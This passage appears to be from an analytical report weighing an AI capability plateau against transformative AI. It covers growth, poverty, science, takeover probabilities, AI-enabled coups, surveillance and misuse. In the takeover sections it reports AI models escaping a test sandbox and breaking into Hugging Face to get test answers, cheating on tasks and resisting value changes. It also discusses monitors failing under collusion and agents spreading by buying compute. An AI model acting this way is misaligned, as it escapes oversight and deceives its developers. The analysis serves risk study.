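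If they are right, the largest economic gains require the most dangerous version of the transformative path, and a plateau gives up far less compared with a future in which people stay in charge. But they may overstate the bottleneck. One person's decision can apply to one factory or a thousand, so a small number of human decisions might direct an ever larger economy. How much of the gains would be lost by keeping people in control is then a matter of degree, and nobody has measured it.

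### Forty years of growth

If consumption grows at a continuously compounded rate *g*, it is multiplied by e^(*gt*) after *t* years. Over forty years, consumption roughly doubles at 1.75 percent growth (e^0.7) and reaches about 55 times its starting level at 10 percent (e^4).

| Growth over 40 years | Consumption at the end (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1.75% a year | 2.0 |
| 1.75% a year, plus 1.3 points for the first ten years | 2.3 |
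| 3.5% a year | 4.1 |
| 5% a year | 7.4 |
| 10% a year | 55 |
| 20% a year | about 3,000 |

The second row adds the highest estimate of Filippucci and colleagues to the growth rate that Growiec and Prettner use for a world without AI takeover. This makes little difference because the boost lasts only while firms are adopting the technology. The baseline growth rate may also be too high, since Growiec and Prettner point out that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research could slow growth without transformative AI. At 1 percent a year, consumption would rise by only about half in 40 years.

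The last row is hard to take literally, because the economy might run short of energy, land or materials long before it had grown three-thousandfold. Even so, the loss from a permanent plateau would be enormous if full automation brought close to 10 percent annual growth for a few decades.

A temporary plateau costs much less than the table might suggest. Suppose AI stalls for ten years and 10 percent growth then begins. Without the plateau, consumption would reach 55 times today's level after 40 years. With it, consumption is only 24 times today's level at that point, less than half as much, but it reaches 55 times about eight years later.

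These multiples also overstate the loss of wellbeing, because extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich. When Growiec and Prettner assume that its value falls at a realistic rate as people get richer, they find that almost no risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth.

### Why many economists expect much less

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists and several hundred other people to forecast the US economy. The economists' median forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year. They expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050 even in a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including software engineering, and robots can help in any home or factory.

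The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, translates this into a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, compared with $43.7 trillion on the economists' overall forecast. If these forecasts are right, missing out on rapid AI progress would leave the economy about 20 percent smaller in that year. The comparison understates the loss from a plateau, because the lower figure already includes some chance of rapid progress.

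The economists gave several reasons. Earlier technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build. Populations are ageing, and trade wars or political conflict could offset some of the gains. No developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

The lack of precedent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no earlier technology could replace people in every task. Shortages of energy and equipment are a more serious objection to the model above, since Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and other hardware will keep up with computing power. They also leave out human physical work. If AI could do all the thinking but robots remained clumsy or expensive, physical work could become the bottleneck.

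However, the survey and the model conflict less than they seem to. The rapid scenario describes AI that surpasses people at *most* tasks, whereas the growth explosion requires machines to do *all* the essential ones. If even a few essential tasks still need people, growth again depends on those people. Someone could reasonably expect 3.5 percent growth from the first kind of AI and 20 percent from the second.

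The economists are also unsure of their forecasts; their 80 percent range for annual growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario is 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The same survey paper cites Erdil and Besiroglu, who give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Both that estimate and the 3.5 percent figure are informed guesses.

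### Gains that continue after AI stops improving

The use of AI can keep growing after its capabilities plateau. Before electric power, factories were built around one large engine that drove the machines through belts. Electricity made a better kind of factory possible, but only if manufacturers were willing to redesign the old ones, as Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. The delay in adopting the better design came from the factories, not the electric motor.

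Carollo and colleagues found that most US firms either don't use AI or don't use it very intensively. Furman told Feng in July 2026 that perhaps 10 percent of firms had worked out how to get large gains from AI. He said most had not yet used it on any scale, and some had become less productive because they had hired many people to explore it before learning how to apply it. Businesses were using only a small part of what existing models could do, he said, so they would have more to use even if the models never improved again. He expects US labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, far below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

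New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few potential users remain. Filippucci and colleagues fit such curves to AI, using electricity as the model for slow adoption, computers and the internet for medium, and mobile phones for fast. They expect 30 to about 60 percent of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany to use AI in their core business by 2034. Even at the upper figure, about four in ten firms would still have most of the benefit ahead of them.

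Stable technology might even encourage firms to invest in using it. A firm that expects its tools to be out of date within a year has little reason to retrain its staff or rebuild its procedures around them. On a plateau, that investment would keep its value longer.

Once adoption is complete, the economy stays permanently richer than it would have been without AI, but AI no longer makes it grow faster. The Penn Wharton Budget Model illustrates how this might look. Karger and colleagues report that it projects AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by 3.7 percent by 2075, so the average yearly gain over the last four decades is less than half that of the first.

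### Who would lose most from slower growth

About 800 million people lived on less than $3 a day in 2025, according to the World Bank. They have the most to gain from growth, if it reaches them. If the income of someone on $3 a day grows by 1.75 percent a year, it takes 40 years to reach $6. At 10 percent, it takes seven years, and after 40 years the income is about $164 a day.

Plateau-level AI may help the poorest countries least. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that in the G7 economies, AI can speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in the most exposed sectors, such as finance and software, but only about 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. In poor countries, a much larger share of people work in farming and a much smaller share in finance. Transformative AI with capable robots could raise output on farms and building sites too.

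But faster growth would not necessarily reach people in poverty. In a model by Korinek that Karger and colleagues describe, output could grow by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. People who own no machines or shares would then depend on transfers, possibly from companies in another country. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could also stop developing countries from growing quickly in the way several did in the twentieth century. Even in the survey's much milder "rapid" scenario, economists expect the richest tenth of US households to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050.

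Some extreme poverty could end without faster growth. Giving $3 a day to each of the 800 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $880 billion a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Getting money to the right people in poor or war-torn countries is difficult, so the true cost would be higher. Still, if extreme poverty lasted through a long plateau, the lack of transformative AI would be only part of the reason.

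### Scientific results and the need for experiments

By late 2026, AI had made its most striking scientific advances in mathematics. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. That month, OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2.

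A third result concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but the other half of this famous problem, the "mass gap", was still open late that month, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The committee objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

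These results show that AI that is far from economically transformative can solve problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If AI plateaued at its late 2026 level, mathematicians would keep that ability and could still try it on many more problems. The economic value is less clear. The matrix result, for example, describes what happens as the tables become very large, so it doesn't by itself make today's computers faster.

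Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build or grow anything. In other fields, such as medicine, the time experiments take limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose a project requires six years of thinking and four years of experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 years instead of ten. If AI makes it a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over four years. A purely mathematical ten-year project would take one year with the tenfold speed-up and a few days with the thousandfold one.

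By this reasoning, theoretical physics, computer science and cryptography would lose the most from an early plateau, because they have the most to gain from smarter AI. Particle physicists, by contrast, need accelerators to find out which of several consistent theories is true. Fusion engineers have to build and run a reactor to learn how long its walls will last. Climate scientists and astronomers often have to wait for natural events to produce the data they need.

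More capable AI could also shorten the experiments by choosing better ones, replacing some with simulations, or running laboratories day and night. The scenarios that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents show how much this depends on the level at which AI plateaus. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student. In the moderate scenario, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. In the rapid scenario, autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or even days. The systems of late 2026 were far beyond the slow scenario in mathematics, but the ability to prove theorems is not evidence that AI can run a laboratory.

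Whether a plateau's economic gains last also depends on science. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to growth to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. In Growiec and Prettner's model, income per person in an economy that depends on people grows only as fast as technology improves. If plateau-level AI doubled the pace of technical progress, growth would rise from 1.75 to 3.5 percent a year, and consumption would quadruple in 40 years instead of doubling. But much of this gain could disappear if each discovery takes more effort than the last.

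If the economists in the survey are right, the loss therefore shrinks quickly as the plateau level rises. AI that doubled the pace of technical progress would deliver the 3.5 percent growth they expect in the rapid scenario, so stopping there would lose little. If full automation would instead bring growth of 10 percent or more, a plateau at this level would lose more than nine tenths of the consumption that people could have had after 40 years. Growiec and Prettner add that automating all research would be enough to start such a growth explosion, even if people still did some of the work in production. The threshold for explosive growth may therefore be closer to the abilities AI already shows in mathematics than to those it would need to run a whole economy.

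## How far a plateau lowers the risks of misaligned AI and concentrated power

The abilities that would bring the largest economic and scientific gains could also let AI systems, or the few people who command them, take control of the world. A plateau removes most of the danger from AI systems for as long as it lasts. It reduces the danger from people less, because governments can use existing AI to control their populations, and enforcing a plateau could give them more power.

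### The steps to an AI takeover

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want. To take over, it would also need the capability to outmanoeuvre governments, companies and armies, and an opportunity, such as access to money, computers or weapons. People would also have to fail to correct it in time.

A plateau stops AI from becoming more capable, and in particular from taking over AI research, which could make capability grow faster than people can check it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The university researchers were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that automation would lead to explosive progress.

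A plateau only partly limits the opportunity for misaligned AI to do harm. Growiec and Prettner expect companies to hand decisions to AI because it cuts costs, and competition to force more cautious companies to follow. That pressure exists with less capable AI too. But on a plateau people can still do most of the work themselves, so they can take decisions back if something goes wrong.

A plateau helps here mainly by giving people more time to align AI. It doesn't by itself give AI better goals. As Growiec and Prettner point out, alignment has to succeed before an AI takes control, because afterwards the AI would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. With weaker systems, people can make mistakes, notice them and try again.

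### A probability tree for AI catastrophe

Growiec and Prettner turn a similar sequence into a formula:

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Here "doom" means human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the terms are:

- *p*₁, the probability that someone builds transformative AI within a chosen period
- *p*₂, the probability that AI takes over, if someone builds it
- *p*₃, the probability that the AI's goals are misaligned from the start, if it takes over
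- *p*₄, the probability that an AI with good initial goals is not corrigible, meaning that it won't accept changes when those goals turn out to be flawed

The left-hand product covers an AI that is misaligned when it takes over, and the right-hand one covers an AI that starts well but goes wrong later. For example, its factories might release a pollutant that turns out decades later to be deadly, and the AI might refuse to change course.

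If every probability is 0.5, the left-hand product is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, and the right-hand one is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. The total is 18.75 percent, which Growiec and Prettner round to 19.

On a plateau *p*₁ is zero, so the formula gives a risk of zero. On the transformative path *p*₁ is 1, and the same assumptions give a risk of 37.5 percent, which is the figure to compare with the break-even risk. The table shows how much this figure can differ from the overall risk in four of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios. They chose the probabilities to show how well-known estimates of doom could arise, so the inputs are illustrative and not forecasts.

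| Scenario | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Overall risk | Risk if someone builds transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 68% |
| Radically agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 38% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Nothing ever changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The "radically agnostic" and "Machines of Loving Grace" scenarios have almost the same overall risk, but a plateau is worth nearly twice as much in the agnostic one. Even in the most sceptical scenario, the risk is higher if someone builds transformative AI, because the overall figure is low largely due to doubt that anyone will.

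### Whether AI below the transformative level could take over

Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it is transformative. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. Their assumption about takeover also needs testing, since an AI might be able to defeat people without being able to do all their jobs.

AI below the transformative level can already escape control. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to the models' use of misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

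However, the models were still trying to do what their developers had asked. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says, "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Anthropic found three incidents involving its Claude models but no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own (Virtualization Review, 2026). People were also still able to step in, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training for two weeks in response to the break-in.

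Current models can be dishonest, ignore instructions or exploit loopholes in a task, but their failures are usually related to the task. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, calls this pattern "bounded misalignment". A model might follow the letter of an instruction but miss its purpose, or break an obvious rule to finish the task. Models generally don't pretend to do one job while secretly working towards an unrelated goal.

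If Barak is right, people can use AI to supervise AI. A model assigned to catch cheating by other models will mostly try to do so, and adding monitors makes detection more likely. Extra monitors would be useless if all the models shared a secret goal, because they would hide one another's cheating.

Barak, who writes that his opinions do not represent OpenAI or Harvard, can't rule out that models will begin to scheme as they become more capable. Scheming also becomes harder to test for as models get better at recognising tests. There is some evidence that current models can resist correction. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resisted a change to its values.

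Misalignment could also build up over successive generations of AI. Barak expects that if each generation helps to build the next, misalignment will grow or shrink rather than stay exactly level. It would be almost seven times as large after 20 generations if it grew by 10 percent each time, while about an eighth would remain if it shrank at that rate. A plateau stops this process, which prevents further misalignment if it was growing but forgoes further improvement if it was shrinking.

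Even without new generations of AI, agents could slip out of human control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Such agents might not need to be transformative to do this. But on a plateau, defenders would have equally capable AI and years to study how the agents behave, so the agents seem more likely to become a lasting nuisance, like computer viruses, than to conquer the world.

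The risk of takeover on a plateau is probably small, but it is higher if AI plateaus at a more capable level. It could also grow while capabilities stay fixed, if people put the same imperfect systems in charge of more weapons, power grids and banks.

### Estimates of the risk on the transformative path

Nobody can calculate the risk of takeover from past cases, because there are none. All published estimates are judgements, and they cover different outcomes and periods.

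In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 percent, and some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the paper's own survey, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a similar question before the event began, though people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

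The same kind of selection affects the estimates AI company staff gave publicly in 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm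 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Williams's figure is the most useful for judging a plateau because he states what happens if nobody slows down. The other figures combine the danger of advanced AI with the chance that it never arrives.

Professional and amateur forecasters tend to be more optimistic. In March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with about 3 percentage points due to AI. Growiec and Prettner also list a figure of 0.38 percent from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasters have little incentive to predict extinction, because they could not be rewarded for being right.

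Superforecasters also have a poor recent record on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. This is a good reason to distrust low risk estimates that rely on transformative AI being far away, but a weaker reason to distrust those that rely on people keeping control, because a forecaster who misjudges the speed of AI can still be right about its dangers.

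*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey question, and almost all gave loss of control as the most likely cause of existential catastrophe. But language models learn from what people write, so their agreement adds little to the human estimates.

Much of the disagreement comes from how people picture AI. Growiec and Prettner cite research that found two camps among AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The Hugging Face break-in is unlikely to settle the argument, because the first camp sees a tool that went much too far in doing its job and the second sees an early version of the agent it fears.

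These estimates fall on both sides of many plausible limits on acceptable risk. Suppose a plateau has 90 percent of the value of success, so that the break-even risk is 10 percent. Someone who takes the researchers' median of 5 percent at face value would build transformative AI, and someone who takes the mean of 16.2 percent would not. But if the median researcher also thinks there is only an even chance that anyone builds it, the risk if it is built is 10 percent, exactly break-even.

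*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, asked national security practitioners how much risk of an AI-induced catastrophe they would accept to maintain US leadership in AI. Sixty-one percent thought the actual risk was already at or above their limit. The survey closed before the summer's incidents.

### Removing risk or postponing it

A permanent plateau removes the risk of takeover by transformative AI, while a temporary one only postpones that risk unless people use the time to find safer ways of developing such AI.

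Suppose that building transformative AI now carries the 37.5 percent risk from the tree, and that a ban has a 2 percent chance of failing each year. After 50 years, there is a 64 percent chance that the ban has failed. If building AI is then just as dangerous as before, the total risk is 0.64 × 37.5 percent, or about 24 percent. After 200 years, the ban has almost certainly failed, and the total risk is close to the original 37.5 percent.

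The result is better if research makes progress during the ban. If it halves both *p*₃ and *p*₄ to 0.25, the risk of building transformative AI falls to

0.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 22 percent,

and the total risk over 50 years falls to about 14 percent. Many people would consider a delay valuable even if it reduced the final risk much less.

This progress is not guaranteed. Researchers can test ideas on plateau-level AI, but the behaviour that worries Barak might appear only in more capable systems. A strict ban could also prohibit the experiments they need. And if computer chips keep getting cheaper during the ban, whoever breaks it could train a much more powerful AI at once, leaving less time to notice problems along the way.

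A plateau caused by technical limits has no yearly chance of ending through political failure, but a breakthrough could still end it, perhaps after people had stopped preparing for advanced AI.

### How AI could let a few people rule

In Growiec and Prettner's tree, transformative AI poses no existential risk if people stay in control. But the people in control could impose a global totalitarian regime. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts such a regime as an existential catastrophe if it never ends, even if nobody dies. The transformative path is therefore more dangerous than the tree implies.

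Rulers have always depended on many people who can refuse to help them. A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers to follow orders. A dictator needs police to make arrests, officials to collect taxes, and workers to keep the power plants running. Soldiers have declined to fire on crowds, officials have leaked plans or resigned, and general strikes have brought down governments. If AI could do all these jobs, a small group could seize power and keep it without anyone else's cooperation.

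Such an AI-enabled coup could happen in several ways. A president could gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. A developer could secretly train AI to be loyal to the company's leaders and then sell it to the army. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else could.

Barak worries about a milder version, in which a democratic government uses AI officials to go after its political opponents. The AI would not leak, blow the whistle or resign. Existing laws were not written for what AI makes possible, such as identifying anonymous critics or automating high-stakes decisions about millions of people. He adds that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to restrain.

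One proposed safeguard is to train AI to refuse to help with a power grab. Barak doubts this would work, because an AI on a classified military network can't read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may not know what it is taking part in. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for AI companies to build systems that decide for themselves when to defy a government. He would rather give powerful AI to the institutions that oversee the government, and to journalists and ordinary citizens.

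A coup of this kind would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust AI with weapons and government systems, and they would have few loyal people to check what it was doing.

### Why a plateau makes a coup harder

A plateau gives rivals time to catch up. A group can use its AI to overpower everyone else only if that AI is much better than theirs, and such a lead is hard to keep once the best systems stop improving.

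It is uncertain whether AI would spread in this way without a plateau. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of experts, 46 percent expected the ability to develop frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, while 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Which happens probably depends on whether the best AI keeps getting more expensive to build. If progress stopped because larger models no longer brought much improvement, the main reason to expect lasting concentration would disappear. But the same spread would put capable AI within reach of criminals and terrorists.

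People also keep their bargaining power on a plateau, because the economy still needs their work. How much this protects them depends on which jobs AI can't do. Ordinary people have a great deal of influence if a ruler still needs millions of soldiers, nurses and builders, but a ruler who needs only a few thousand engineers can pay them well and ignore everyone else.

A plateau also gives the institutions that limit power time to act. Legislatures can pass laws about AI surveillance, courts can hear cases, and voters can see what the technology does before it changes again. Without transformative medicine, dictators still grow old and die. Succession has often given authoritarian countries a chance to change, and an immortal ruler or an AI that carried out a dead ruler's wishes would take that chance away.

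### Surveillance does not need transformative AI

But a ruler can weaken the public without automating the whole economy. Workers can use their bargaining power only if they can organise, and AI is already good at identifying who is organising.

The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. These purchases alone don't show that the technology worked, because places that buy a lot of surveillance technology are also places where unrest is likely.

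Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are and which local officials can't control. If facial-recognition AI curbs unrest, weather that favours protest should lead to less unrest in places that have already bought more of the technology. They found that such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where security agencies had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. Where agencies had both more AI and more high-resolution cameras, the effect was smaller by at least half.

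Other explanations fit the data less well. AI bought by other government departments did not reduce unrest, so the result doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local governments. Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest either. But the estimate for AI alone is fairly imprecise, and in some versions of the analysis it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

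Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers over the following year, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This is a small example of a government coming to depend on fewer people to keep control.

The government's purchases also led to more innovation. Within two years of winning a contract from a security agency in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They became about three times as likely to start exporting. An authoritarian government can therefore use AI to strengthen its hold on power while helping its AI industry grow.

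Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, but their data go back to the early 2010s and concern technology far less capable than the AI of late 2026. Any plateau now under discussion would leave governments with the tools they studied and newer ones that can read messages and summarise what millions of people say. Such a plateau would make a sudden seizure of power much harder but do little to prevent a gradual slide into authoritarian rule.

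### The power needed to enforce a plateau

An enforced plateau, unlike a technical one, requires inspections, and governments could abuse the powers they need to carry them out.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the AI race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. In 2026 such coordination seemed far away. Axios reports that the US Treasury thought America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. But more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

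The danger from those tools depends on what they monitor. As long as training advanced AI takes enormous data centres, inspectors can watch a few buildings and leave everyone else alone. If better algorithms and cheaper chips eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch far more people. A ban that lasts for centuries could therefore require much more surveillance at the end than at the beginning.

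In Barak's view, restricting access to advanced AI, limiting what researchers publish and banning downloadable models might all reduce the risk of misuse or takeover, but they also concentrate AI in fewer hands. He favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks.

Exemptions would be especially dangerous. If a ban allowed governments to continue secret military research, the plateau would apply only to the public, and the exempted officials would have exclusive access to more advanced AI, which would make a coup possible. A country that secretly broke the ban might also gain an overwhelming lead, because its rivals would have stopped.

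Mutual inspection could reduce these dangers, because a treaty under which rival states inspect one another's data centres does not require a single authority to control everything. A world government with its own police might enforce the ban more reliably, but nobody outside it could restrain it.

Forethought uses an example called Strong World Government to show how such a cost can outweigh a reduction in risk. In the example, terrorists can make biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would reduce this risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times.

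Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives without the world government, and 0 if it goes extinct. The expected value without the world government is 0.99 × 100, or 99. With it, survival is certain but the future is worth only 95. Forethought splits the change into two parts:

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

The world government adds 1 point by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 by making the future worse. On these numbers it does more harm than good, although someone who aimed only to minimise existential risk would choose it.

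The result depends on how large the original risk is. If the risk of extinction were 20 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected value without the world government would be only 80, so accepting the 5 percent loss would clearly be worthwhile. Enforcement that removes the whole risk and changes nothing else is worthwhile if the percentage loss is smaller than the risk.

An enforced AI plateau has to pass a harder test, because it also gives up the gains from transformative AI. In the earlier example, the plateau is worth 0.9 and a transformative path with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe is worth 0.8. If enforcement reduces the value of the future by a share *d*, the plateau is better only if

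0.9 × (1 − *d*) > 0.8,

which means that *d* has to be below about 11 percent. A technical plateau with the same benefits would avoid this cost entirely.

An unreliable ban can justify even less loss from enforcement. If the ban has only a 50 percent chance of holding, and humanity faces the same gamble later if it fails, the average value before that loss is 0.85. If the surveillance remains in place whether or not the ban holds, *d* has to be below about 6 percent for the ban to be worthwhile, so a loss as large as the one in Forethought's example would cancel most of the benefit.

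## Continuing misuse of AI during a plateau

A plateau stops AI systems from becoming more capable, but criminals, terrorists and hostile governments can still misuse existing systems. The danger may grow, because abilities that only a few companies can afford today become cheaper and reach more people. Defenders also gain time to prepare, so the safety of a long plateau depends largely on whether they prepare faster than these abilities spread.

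### Why danger can rise while capability stands still

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how falling costs spread AI. In simplified form, they write

performance = *f*(*i*),

where *i* is the money a developer spends on computing power to train a model, and *f* describes how well that money turns into performance. Better chips and algorithms improve *f* over time. A developer with a fixed budget can then train a better model, which is the performance effect. A fixed level of performance also costs less to reach, so more people can afford it, which is the access effect. Both terms come from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who used them for the falling amount of data that training requires.

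The access effect can be very fast. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 each year. If the same trends applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, reproducing it would cost about $170,000 after five years and about $300 after ten. These figures are only illustrative, because language models may not follow the same trends and a technical plateau could also slow efficiency gains.

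While AI is still improving, the leading developers move ahead as others catch up with their older models. When performance reaches a ceiling, others keep catching up and the leaders' advantage shrinks. This makes it harder for one group to overpower everyone else, but it also leaves defenders without better AI than their attackers.

People can also learn to get more out of a model that never changes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, says that outside groups have added software tools to some models and obtained greater hacking abilities than tests had found before release. People could therefore keep discovering unexpected, dangerous abilities in existing models for years after AI stops improving.

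### Models that nobody can recall

Many attackers don't need to train a model, because they can download an open-weight one. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Publishing them has benefits, such as letting hospitals run the model without sending patients' records to another company and letting developers in poorer countries adapt it to local languages. But users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and its developer can't see what they do with it.

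Publication is also irreversible. If a dangerous ability is discovered later, websites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but determined users will have kept their own. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If the gap were similar when a plateau began, a single willing developer or a single successful theft could soon make a model about as capable as the best in the world available for anyone to download.

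Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model before they publish it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can make a model ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as safeguards added after training can, though it may also remove useful abilities. OpenAI used some of the available protections in the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that versions retrained for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. But other research has shown that retraining on harmful examples can disable a model's safeguards.

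Filtering may work better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised, than in hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skills. But it does not change models that are already public.

### Evidence from cyberattacks

Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in cyberattacks. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, with people making only the key decisions.

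At the time of their report, nobody had documented a real attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was misalignment rather than misuse, but it suggests that attackers may soon need to do very little themselves.

The extra damage AI has caused is harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues think AI has very likely contributed to the rise in phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) and deepfakes. Its contribution to the rise in stolen data seems limited. Some of the apparent increase in attacks may reflect better detection. So far, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and more common, which is harmful but far from an existential catastrophe.

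### Evidence from biology

A biological attack could kill far more people, so researchers have tested whether AI gives beginners the necessary skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stand in for building a virus.

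Only four people (5.2 percent) in the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI users tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

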